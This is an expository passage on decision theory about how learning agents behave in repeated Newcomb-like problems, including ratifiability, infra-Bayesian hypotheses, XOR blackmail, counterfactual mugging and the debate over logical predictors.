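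Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and prizes of 10 and 5. With p as before, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. This is the odds-only predictor with smaller prizes. They note that if the predictor instead predicts the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Kosoy's example is of that kind, so the standard guarantees of reinforcement learning apply to it.

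The central concept, ratifiability, comes from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is optimal given that the agent is following that policy. Always one-boxing fails because with p = 1 the box is full, so one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing would pay 15. Always two-boxing passes because with p = 0 the box is empty, so two-boxing pays 5 and one-boxing would pay 0. Any policy in between fails because it sometimes one-boxes when two-boxing would pay 5 more. Always two-boxing is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, and it also has the lowest average payoff.

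Bell and colleagues prove that if an action-value learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that, in the long run, the agent almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or very near the highest. It also assumes that if the policy converges, the agent's estimates converge to the true average payoffs under that policy. Several standard algorithms meet the second assumption if the agent explores forever, its learning rates shrink suitably and the environment changes continuously with the policy.

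Suppose the agent's policy approached p = 1. Its estimates would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, because it would still occasionally try two-boxing and find both boxes full. It would then prefer two-boxing, so its policy couldn't have been approaching p = 1.

Whether such a learner actually reaches two-boxing depends on how it turns estimates into choices. A softmax agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/T), where T is a "temperature" that the designer gradually lowers. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate. In the 10-and-5 problem the gap between the estimates settles at 5, so p settles at 1/(1 + exp(5/T)):

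| Temperature | Probability of one-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.89 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.03 |

The agent earns less as it acts more decisively on what it has learned. An agent that ignored its estimates and tossed a fair coin would average 7.5.

An agent that explores less can earn more. If the agent eventually stops trying some action, Bell and colleagues can prove only that its limiting policy is weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it still takes have the same true average. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. An agent that tried two-boxing early, while its p was low, would have recorded about 5 for it. If it then switched to one-boxing and never tried two-boxing again, it would keep earning 10 a round because its estimate for two-boxing was outdated. A designer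 could hardly rely on this, since the agent would be one-boxing by luck and not because of anything it had learned.

Ratifiable policies are sometimes optimal. In Death in Damascus, another of the paper's examples, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The best policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability, and this is also the only strongly ratifiable one. In a coordination game against a partner with the same policy, where matching on one action yields a reward of 2 and matching on the other yields 1, both pure policies are strongly ratifiable, so a learner may settle on the worse one. Newcomb's problem is an unusually bad case because its only strongly ratifiable policy is the worst available.

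### Who knows the random bits?

Kosoy claims that every learner one-boxes, whereas the theorem of Bell and colleagues rules out convergence to one-boxing. Kosoy resolves most of this apparent conflict late in the thread by pointing out that a perfect predictor requires either that the agent is deterministic or that the predictor has access to the agent's random bits.

If the agent is deterministic, its probability of one-boxing in any round is 0 or 1. Knowing the probability then means knowing the action, so the two kinds of predictor are equivalent. A deterministic agent can still explore by using a pseudorandom generator, which produces a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. A predictor with the program and the seed can work out which rounds the agent will explore in, and it fills or empties the box to match, so the agent's records look like the first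 table in this section. A predictor with only the program can work out just how often the agent explores, so the records look like the second table.

So the same agent learns to one-box against one predictor, while the other pushes it towards two-boxing. Kosoy's original claim is right about the first predictor but too broad for all repeated Newcomb problems. Kosoy raises the second case and calls it harder, because the agent would struggle to discover from experience that the predictor responds to a probability (though an incomplete model might capture it). A single round contains one action and one payoff, and neither reveals p.

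Which case is more realistic is partly an empirical question, and seems to depend on how the agent gets its random numbers and who can see them. Bell and colleagues prefer their model for AI systems because an AI can act at least pseudorandomly, while someone with its source code can predict the distribution of its actions. Even if the code is too complicated to analyse, they add, an observer can estimate the probabilities by running it many times. But someone who has the source code may well have the seed too, and anyone who can run the program with the right seed and memory can predict the action itself, as in Kosoy's case.

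### Predictors that learn and predictors that only read

Neither of these predictors has to learn anything. Demski asked Kosoy what would happen if the agent repeatedly faced a weaker predictor, one much slower than the agent. In reply, Kosoy distinguished two kinds of weak predictor.

One is itself a learning algorithm and predicts from the agent's past choices. In its simplest form, it expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. Yesterday's choice then determines what is in today's box, and in any single round two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But two-boxing today empties tomorrow's box. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that finds the box full and one-boxes forever gets a total value of $10,000,000. If it two-boxes once, spends a round one-boxing on an empty box to restore its record, and carries on as before, it gets

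1,001,000 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10,000,000 = $9,101,000

Here, one-boxing forever is best as long as γ is above 0.001. If the predictor fills the box only after the agent has one-boxed 100 times in a row, γ must be above about 0.93, so the argument for one-boxing can fail if the agent discounts future rewards steeply.

Kosoy concludes that the agent will converge to one-boxing against a predictor of this kind. Because the predictor is weak, the agent's hypotheses can include an exact description of it, so realizability holds and the agent can learn that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. The argument is informal, and it requires an agent that keeps track of its own history, which the learner with two estimates does not do. If that learner one-boxes independently each round with probability p, the chance that it one-boxed yesterday is also p, whatever it does today. Its averages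 are then exactly the same as against the odds-only predictor, so it drifts to two-boxing, even though a longer memory would have let it earn more.

The agent's reason for one-boxing also depends on the predictor. If the predictor knows the realised action, one-boxing coincides with the million being in the box that same round, as in the traditional problem. If it learns from past rounds, one-boxing builds a reputation that helps the agent in later rounds, so even the most committed causal reasoner would do it. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play and thought it outside the spirit of the problem. That objection is fair when the predictor learns from the past, but weaker when it knows the realised action.

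Kosoy's second weak predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does. Suppose it reads the code once and never revises its prediction. If it predicts one-boxing, the agent gets $1,000,000 each round by one-boxing and $1,001,000 by two-boxing. If it predicts two-boxing, the agent gets nothing by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. The agent learns to two-box either way, as Kosoy says it will. A predictor that understands learning algorithms even slightly can foresee this, so the opaque box will be empty and the agent will earn $1,000 a round.

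A program that always one-boxed would have received the million from the same predictor. But the learner can't discover this by experience, because it has only one source code and sees only what the predictor does with that one. Varying its actions doesn't help, since the predictor doesn't respond to them. The agent in ASP was in a similar position, because it knew a fact about the box that stayed the same under both actions it was considering.

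This predictor is hard to learn about because its prediction stays fixed while the agent's choices vary. Reading source code doesn't by itself create this difficulty. A predictor that runs the code in full each round, with the agent's current memory and random bits, is the perfect predictor from the start of this section, and every learner with two estimates does well against it.

### Learners that never settle

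Demski worried that the agent might two-box, or might never settle on either choice. If the agent has settled on two-boxing, the hypothesis that it controls the prediction looks attractive, because under that hypothesis it would get $1 million for one-boxing. If it has settled on one-boxing, the hypothesis that its choice makes no difference to the box looks attractive, because it would then get an extra $1,000 for two-boxing. An agent that favors whichever hypothesis offers the highest payoff could go back and forth between the two hypotheses.

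Kosoy's argument answers the worry for the weak predictor that learns. An agent that two-boxes for long enough sees the box go empty, which undermines the hypothesis that its choices make no difference. For other predictors the worry is legitimate, and Bell and colleagues state it mathematically. They prove that strongly ratifiable policies always exist when the environment changes continuously with the policy, but that learners are sometimes unable to reach them. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it explores. In Death in Damascus it can't converge to any policy, because the only candidate is an even mixture and the agent never mixes evenly.

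Softmax agents can mix, and in simulations they often converge if the temperature falls slowly enough. But the paper constructs a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, where even slow cooling fails. Its only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix all three evenly, and whenever the agent comes close to that policy, changes in its estimates move it away. Bell and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the agent's policy almost surely never converges. They suspect that convergence also fails in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win scores 1, against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. In their simulations of this game, an epsilon-greedy agent kept moving between the three actions in ever longer cycles, but they have not proved that this continues forever.

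In Newcomb's problem, too, an epsilon-greedy agent can fail to settle, and it benefits from not settling. Suppose that, with the 10-and-5 prizes, the agent has one-boxed for a long time, explores very rarely and uses plain averages as its estimates. Its average for one-boxing is about 10. It has two-boxed only once, long ago, and got 5.

1. The agent explores two-boxing twice, finds the box full and gets 15 each time. Its average for two-boxing rises to 11.7, so it switches to two-boxing.
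2. The predictor now expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent gets 5 in each of the next two rounds. Its average for two-boxing drops to 9, and it switches back to one-boxing.
3. The predictor fills the box again, and the agent one-boxes until it has explored enough to push the other average back above 10.

Each period of two-boxing lasts only a few rounds, while the periods of one-boxing grow longer as exploration becomes rarer. The share of rounds in which the agent one-boxes therefore approaches 100%, but its policy never converges, so this doesn't violate the theorem about ratifiable policies. Another result in the paper is that if the shares converge, all actions with a positive share must yield the same reward when the agent sticks to them. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so the share of one-boxing can only converge to 100% or zero.

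The agent's starting choice matters a great deal. If it starts out two-boxing, it has no reason to switch, because it earns 5 a round and nearly always finds an empty box when it tries one-boxing. Only half of Demski's worry applies to this learner, since it is tempted away from one-boxing, but its records give it no reason to return once it has settled on two-boxing. Demski's imagined agent differs because it is optimistic. It acts on the best payoff under any of its hypotheses rather than on the averages it has seen.

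### Comparing policies instead of actions

A learner that faces the odds-only predictor can do better by estimating the value of policies. It could play 100 rounds at p = 0.9 and another 100 at p = 0.1, then compare the totals. If the predictor adjusts promptly, the expected averages are $900,100 and $100,900 a round, and 100 rounds of each are enough to detect so large a difference. The same agent would need millions of rounds to detect the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing within either batch. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work by Albert and Heiner and by Oesterheld on learners that assign values directly to what they choose, such as a policy. These learners converge to the option with the highest evidential expected payoff among those they consider, which is p = 1 here. However, any problem with more than a few states has far more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues leave open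 how practical it would be to learn values for them.

The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues also compares policies. Their predictor reads the agent's policy and, if its accuracy is q, predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2q − 1) + (1 − q)

With q = 1 this is the odds-only predictor. At any fixed p, two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing in their version, so an action-value learner would tend towards two-boxing. Their agent instead computes the expected payoff of each candidate policy and picks the best, so it one-boxed whenever that paid more. Since the agent already knows the rule above, the experiment supports comparing policies as a way of deciding, but makes no progress on the learning problem beyond the work of Bell and colleagues.

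*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar obstacle from a practical direction, studying systems whose deployment changes their environment. A natural method is to deploy a policy, collect data, find the best policy for the environment as it now stands, and repeat. The paper proves that a version of this method converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough. A stable policy is one that retraining would leave unchanged, which closely resembles a ratifiable one. In Newcomb's problem, a designer who deployed p = 0.9 would find the box full in 90% of rounds whatever the agent did, and would retrain it to two-box. The box would be empty in the next data set, and retraining would produce two-boxing again, so two-boxing is a stable policy that earns $1,000 a round.

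According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later methods share this limitation. Some let the environment adjust gradually and others include several competing agents, but all aim at stable policies, which the paper describes as suboptimal. Its goal is an algorithm that converges to the policy with the highest payoff after the environment has responded. For the odds-only predictor, that policy would be one-boxing.

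## Which other predictor problems can be learned by repetition?

In the repeated Newcomb's problem, a learner that only records how much each action has paid will one-box if the predictor knows which action it will take. The same learner makes an expensive mistake in XOR blackmail, a problem designed so that agents lose money if they treat every correlation as control.

Brittany Gelb, in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the problem these numbers. In each round there is a 1% chance that termites infest the agent's house and do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer may send a letter demanding $1,000, which claims that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The letter goes out only when this claim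 is true. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of".)

An agent that pays gets the letter in the 99% of rounds without termites. An agent that refuses gets it only in the 1% of rounds with termites. Neither policy has any effect on the termites, so the average costs per round are

paying: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

refusing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

A learner that keeps one estimate for paying and one for refusing, however, loses $1,000 whenever it pays after a letter. Whenever it refuses, it turns out to have termites and loses $1,000,000. It therefore learns to pay, as an evidential reasoner would, whereas a causal reasoner would refuse. On average, it loses $990 more per round than if it always refused. The learner only chooses once a letter has arrived, so its records omit how often letters arrive, which is the one thing its policy affects.

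### Hypotheses that leave something open

The learner might do better with a model of the blackmailer, but a complete model would have to include the blackmailer's model of the agent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains why the agent can't have such a model. An agent has to do calculations with all of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must be easier to compute than the agent itself, and a predictor that simulates the agent is not. Self-reference is also a problem, since an agent that could compute the prediction could then do the opposite. So when the environment contains a powerful predictor, realizability fails, and the usual theorems that a Bayesian's forecasts will approach the truth no longer apply.

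Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for this situation. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis assigns a definite probability to everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of environments that share some regularity and may differ in every other way. The set must be convex, meaning that if it contains two environments, it also contains every weighted mixture of them.

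Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, including some in which the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A Bayesian could try to imitate the hypothesis by averaging over the set, but the average would be a single distribution with definite odds for the odd-numbered bits, and those odds might be badly wrong.

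To choose a policy, the agent values each one by its worst case within the set. If U(π, e) is the expected payoff of policy π in environment e, the value of a hypothesis M is

V(M) = max over π of [ min over e in M of U(π, e) ]

This is the maximin rule. Suppose a hypothesis only limits the probability of rain to between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is then worth $30, and one that pays $100 if it stays dry is worth $55. Together they are worth $100, since one of them is sure to pay, although their separate values add up to only $85. No single probability of rain would give these three values.

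V(M) is the average payoff that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew M to be true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret relative to this guarantee. Over T rounds, an agent's regret for M is T × V(M) minus its expected total payoff, in whichever environment in M makes the difference largest. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each covers only part of what happens, and the agent has to learn which guarantees hold. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best true guarantee.

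Reasoning from the worst case can be needlessly pessimistic. Aryal and colleagues tested it on lever machines where one lever might be a trap. In risky worlds, their infra-Bayesian agent did at least as well as classical Bayesian agents. In a relatively safe world, its regret was substantially higher because it kept allowing for a danger that was mostly absent. However, the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. If a more informative hypothesis is also true and the agent considers it, low regret requires the agent to earn the larger reward which that hypothesis guarantees.

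### Two incomplete models of the blackmailer

In the 2019 thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy uses this idea to argue that a learner will come to refuse the blackmailer. To do so, Kosoy compares two incomplete models.

Φ₁ fixes the probability of termites at 1%, whatever the agent does, and doesn't specify when letters arrive. Kosoy writes that the probability stays the same whether or not a letter has come. This must refer to the rate over all rounds, since for an agent that refuses, a letter always means termites.

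Φ₂, the belief that would tempt an agent to pay, is that there are no termites in any round in which the agent pays. This belief is wrong about physical causes, but the agent will never see a counterexample.

| Model | Guarantee if the agent pays | Guarantee if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | −$11,000 | −$10,000 |
| Φ₂ | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Φ₁ and Φ₂ together | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |

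Under Φ₁, the worst case for a payer is getting a letter in every round, which adds $1,000 to the average termite damage of $10,000. A refuser loses only the $10,000.

Under Φ₂, paying would prevent termites, but the agent can pay only if it gets a letter, and Φ₂ does not imply that any letter will come. In the worst case, no letter ever comes and the house has termites in every round, so the agent loses $1,000,000 a round under either policy. Since both policies have the same value under Φ₂, the hypothesis can't affect the choice between them, however probable the agent thinks it is.

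Φ₂ still loses when the true rate of termites is added to it, as in the last row of the table, so its vagueness is not the only reason it loses. If paying prevents termites and yet 1% of rounds have them, no letter can reach a payer in those rounds. The worst case for a payer is then a letter in all the remaining rounds, which costs $10,990. Payers really do lose that amount, and refusing is still better by $990.

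So an agent that considers Φ₁ and has low regret can't keep paying forever, because it would fall $990 a round short of a guarantee that holds. The agent has to judge its policy over whole rounds, including those without a letter, but it doesn't have to work out how the blackmailer operates or stop believing Φ₂.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that pays averages 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 a round, and one that refuses averages nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying seems only to lose the agent $100, so causal and evidential reasoners both refuse.

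In the 2019 thread, Kosoy thought that incomplete models would fail here. A learner's hypotheses normally predict the next observation from past actions and observations, but this predictor responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy's learner could not represent hypotheses with this dependence, and Kosoy found it unclear how any agent could discover it from experience. The demand and the reward never occur in the same round. An agent that always pays finds $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads, which is consistent with heads bringing $10,000 regardless, while one that always refuses finds nothing on heads and could guess that heads never brings a reward.

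This seems too strong for an agent that is willing to change its policy for long stretches. Such an agent would receive the money on heads during stretches when it paid on tails, and not during stretches when it refused. It still couldn't tell whether the predictor was responding to its present policy or to its past payments, but either belief would give it a reason to pay if it cared enough about later rounds.

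Kosoy's own remedy in 2019 was to let the agent commit before the toss, where the predictor can see it. Each round then starts with an ordinary action, "commit to paying" or "don't commit". If the predictor expects an uncommitted agent to refuse, committing earns $4,950 on average and not committing earns nothing. The predictor's rule now links something the agent did to something it later observed, so the agent can test that rule. Demski worried that an ignorant agent might commit to something foolish, and Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire. Kosoy also doubted that every sophisticated agent needs this ability, because it was unclear whether counterfactual mugging is a fair problem.

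By the time of the AXRP interview, Kosoy had a way to avoid the commitment. The agent considers a hypothesis in which the predictor may make any prediction, but a prediction that turns out false sends the agent to a state of infinite utility. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore every case where its own behaviour would show the prediction to be false. It therefore chooses the best policy assuming the prediction is correct. Experience never contradicts the hypothesis, because a perfect predictor never errs.

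Kosoy admits that the infinite reward was an ad hoc device at first. In the later version, a false prediction leads to an empty set of outcomes, which represents a contradiction. Gelb's formalization works with losses between 0 and 1, and lets the probability of a contradiction simply go missing, so that it adds no loss. For XOR blackmail, in dollars, this gives:

| | Loss if the prediction is "pays" | Loss if the prediction is "refuses" | Worst case |
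|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Agent refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The $0 arises because an agent wrongly expected to refuse gets no letter in the 99% of rounds without termites. In the other 1% it gets a letter and pays, which is a contradiction, so these rounds add nothing. Refusing is again the better policy. The same method favours paying in counterfactual mugging and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

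An agent that plans to pay the mugger must still choose to pay after seeing tails. An ordinary update would discard the heads branch, and the agent would refuse. Infra-Bayesian updating also keeps two numbers for each environment: the expected payoff from branches that did not happen, and the prior probability of the branch that did. For the environment where the predictor expected payment, these are $5,000 and 0.5, so paying is worth 5,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950. For the environment where the predictor expected refusal, the first number is zero, so refusing is worth $0. The other two combinations, in which the prediction is wrong, are contradictions. The agent therefore pays after tails, as planned.

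Experience can count against such a hypothesis, because a false prediction has an even chance of being exposed in every round. Suppose an agent always pays on tails but finds no money on heads. This fits the hypothesis only if the predictor wrongly expected a refusal in exactly those rounds where the coin then happened to land heads. Under the hypothesis, the probability of ten such rounds is at most 1 in 1,024. So the agent can find out whether paying delivers the $4,950 the hypothesis guarantees, even though it never observes the counterfactual.

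### Choices in situations that never arise

This test is not available if the agent never reaches the situation that would expose a false prediction. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, so a policy has two parts, what to do on seeing the million-dollar box empty and what to do on seeing it full. This limitation matters in one version of the problem but not in another.

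In the empty-box version, a perfect predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. In the full-box version, it fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

| If empty | If full | Payoff, empty-box version | Payoff, full-box version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
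| One-box | Two-box | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent solves the empty-box version. If it would one-box on seeing an empty box, the predictor can't show it an empty box without being proved wrong. The box is therefore full, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

The method fails in the full-box version. One of the two best policies is to two-box on empty and one-box on full. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects an agent with this policy to two-box on full, so it leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both boxes, just as the predictor expected. Nothing exposes the mistake, because the agent never sees a full box. The policy therefore guarantees only $1,000, the same as always two-boxing, so the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to one-box on full.

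Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. Informally, the agent's payoff must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Gelb defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π, if everything that can happen under π is consistent with π*, then π is also optimal. The full-box version fails this condition. An agent that always two-boxes only ever sees an empty box and takes both. This is consistent with the good policy in the third row of the table, but the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition because both sides of the coin have probability 0.5.

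A little noise makes the full-box version learnable by repetition. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to two-box on full, it still fills the box by accident with probability ε. Each round then has probability ε of exposing a false expectation of two-boxing. With ε = 0.01, a false expectation would survive 100 rounds with a probability of about 37% and 1,000 rounds with a probability of about 0.004%. In a single round, the policies in the last two rows still have the same guarantee. Over many rounds, the guarantee for one-boxing on full approaches $1,000,000 a round, while always two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000ε a round, or $11,000 when ε = 0.01. (Gelb requires ε to be below 0.999, the point at which the two would be equal.) Of Gelb's examples, this is the only one where the best policy depends on the number of rounds.

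If the predictor makes no such accidents, the agent could supply the noise by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. This works if the predictor fills the box according to the action the agent would really take, accidents included, so that even an agent that intends to two-box sometimes finds the box full. Learners need some random exploration anyway, but Kosoy still calls the solution "a little hacky". Kosoy and Appel's other repair gives impossible situations an infinitesimal probability, but makes the mathematics much more complicated.

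One could instead accept pseudocausality as the right standard of fairness and regard the full-box version as an unfair test. Kosoy is undecided about this. A learner could succeed in the full-box version by comparing whole policies, as it could against the odds-only predictor, and this weakens the case for calling the test unfair. The learner would get $1,000,000 after choosing the third row and $1,000 after choosing the fourth, so it would soon prefer the third. The drawback is again the number of policies, which exceeds a million with 20 possible observations and two actions.

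### What has been proved

Kosoy's 2019 treatment of XOR blackmail is an informal argument, introduced with "I believe". In the 2021 interview, Kosoy makes the much broader claim that in every pseudocausal problem with a correct predictor, an agent that plays repeatedly and has the relevant hypothesis in its prior will converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff. Later work has proved parts of this claim.

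Gelb's theorem states that if a problem is pseudocausal, then as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the best result achievable under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis approaches the best result achievable in the problem. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the problem. The proof generalizes the calculation with ε. If an agent follows π*, a false prediction can hurt it only in a round where the prediction might be exposed. The probability that m such predictions all go unexposed shrinks exponentially with m, so the harm is confined to a limited number of rounds, which matter less as γ approaches 1.

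The theorem concerns optimal policies and does not supply an algorithm for learning them. Appel and Kosoy give an algorithm and prove regret bounds for it when the hypotheses are ordinary convex sets. One of its two parts makes forecasts by imitating a betting market, an idea taken partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts conflict with it. The market chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth from growing, so no bettor can keep profiting. The error in each round is a squared distance between probability distributions, and is at most 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the forecasts' total error relative to a true hypothesis stays below about 12, with 99% confidence, however many rounds there are. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overstate the agent's reward. Without it, the market could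 keep forecasting a reward of 0.9 when the true reward was 0.8, since neither number conflicts with the hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7.

The other part of the algorithm chooses actions by looking for a mixture that keeps regret low for every hypothesis that roughly agrees with the forecasts, and that yields informative results if one of the other hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient for how well this can be done when "roughly" means within a tolerance ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough forecasts are available, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

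They also show that in environments with several states, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while the best earlier bound grew with the power 2/3. To cut average regret to a tenth, an agent needs about 100 times as many rounds under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. They also improve the bound in Kosoy's own *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), making it proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square.

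These bounds apply to Kosoy's two models of the blackmailer, which are ordinary sets if we treat the agent's policy for a round as a single action. They don't automatically extend to Gelb's hypotheses, because Appel and Kosoy require non-empty sets, which excludes contradictions. The two results together therefore don't yet prove everything Kosoy claimed in 2021.

Both results also assume that the agent already has a suitable hypothesis, and neither provides a fast way to calculate with it. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for environments with several states is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same square-root growth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies efficiency in the simpler case of lever machines.

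## Why were the purely logical cases dropped as requirements?

The results on XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging depend on many rounds, in which the agent can test its hypotheses. The agent can't do this in a single encounter between two known programs. In August 2019, Kosoy and Demski discussed whether a decision theory must handle that case too, in the comments on a post by Finnveden about how far decision theory was from complete. Finnveden thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had given the right answers to the standard puzzles. But no formal theory yet produced all of those answers, and it was very unclear how such a theory would extend to harder cases.

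Kosoy had never been convinced that "logical ASP" is a fair problem, and said so in a thread with Demski. Demski replied, "I'm fine with dropping the purely logical cases as desiderata", and wanted the learning versions to replace them. Neither claimed to have proved that logical ASP is meaningless, and the field made no joint decision about it. Demski continued to discuss ASP in the same thread, imagining an agent and a predictor that have each other's source code.

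### ASP as a test

Other researchers did treat ASP as a test. Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, asks that an agent act as though it controls any part of its environment that runs or reasons about the agent. Such an agent would pay in counterfactual mugging and one-box in both Newcomb's problem and ASP. Benson-Tilsen calls this a key open problem and gives an example with no outside predictor, in which an agent whose computing power grows over time has to coordinate with its earlier versions. Those versions knew less about which policies are good, so it is unclear when the later agent should carry out their plans.

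*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) shows how the test worked in practice. It starts with an agent that estimates the payoff of each action and sometimes explores at random. If this agent normally one-boxes and the weak predictor can't foresee when it will explore, the agent abandons one-boxing, just as an action-value learner does against the odds-only predictor. The post proposed making exploration predictable, but it now opens with a warning that the article has major flaws.

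### Where does the agent get its model?

Kosoy's opening comment in the 2019 thread had a broader target than ASP. In it, Kosoy criticised academic philosophers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind functional decision theory, for assuming that the agent already has a model of the world, such as a causal graph, and then asking what it should choose. Kosoy thinks that learning a model and choosing an action can't be separated, because a type of world model means little without an algorithm for learning models of that type.

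Two theorists might disagree about whether a causal graph of Newcomb's problem should have an arrow from the agent's choice to the money. One leaves it out because the predictor filled the box earlier, while the other includes it because the money reliably goes with the choice. They can't settle this by inspecting the graph. But if the agent has a rule for drawing arrows, such as drawing one wherever its own randomized trials show an effect, the rule determines whether the arrow belongs. In the logical version, the agent is given the predictor's source code, with no explanation of how it got the code or why it trusts it.

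Chris Leong, another contributor to the thread, objected that using a model which separates learning from choice is different from believing that they are separate. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but one can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing this, because the formula only has to work as an approximation. This is a fair defence of simplified models in general, but it helps less with Newcomb's problem, where the simplification leaves out the disputed question of whether the agent should regard the money as depending on its choice.

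Demski strongly agreed with Kosoy that learning and decision theory belong together, but this premise doesn't rule out the logical version. A logical inductor is itself a learner, and an agent might learn from quite different experiences that published source code is usually genuine. The agent could then have good reason to believe the code of the first predictor it meets. Kosoy's argument shows that a problem should come with an explanation of how the agent could know the rules, but not that the agent must have played the same game before.

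### A predictor in one line

One of Kosoy's arguments began as a half-serious joke about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure if we count filling the box and one-boxing as cooperation. A "predictor" could be a program with a single instruction to defect, accompanied by a comment that has no effect when the program runs: "I am defecting only because I know you will defect."

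In Newcomb's problem, this program would always leave the opaque box empty. One-boxing then earns nothing and two-boxing earns $1,000, so any agent that understands the program two-boxes, and the comment is true for every sensible opponent. The predictor in ASP is also right when it leaves the box empty for an agent that two-boxes, so a record of successful predictions is not enough to tell the two programs apart.

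They would treat other agents differently. The ASP predictor would fill the box for a program that it could prove one-boxes, while the one-line program wouldn't fill it for anyone. But this difference almost disappears as the ASP predictor is made weaker. If its proof search is short enough, it may be able to prove one-boxing only for a program that consists of the instruction to take one box. A general-purpose agent could then get the million only by becoming that program, which would make it useless for anything else. Kosoy concludes that the idea of a weak predictor becomes absurd in the limit, and may already be absurd before that.

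Demski granted that some predictors must be so weak that the agent should ignore them. That doesn't mean the agent should ignore every weak predictor, since a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. The example is a stronger objection to making ASP a requirement, because a rule that every adequate theory must one-box in ASP has to specify which predictors count, and "weaker than the agent" is too broad because it includes the one-line program.

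Some real programs also respond to labels in each other's code. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string announcing cooperation, and otherwise defected. Filan doubts that this strategy makes sense on reflection, but thinks such simple checks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

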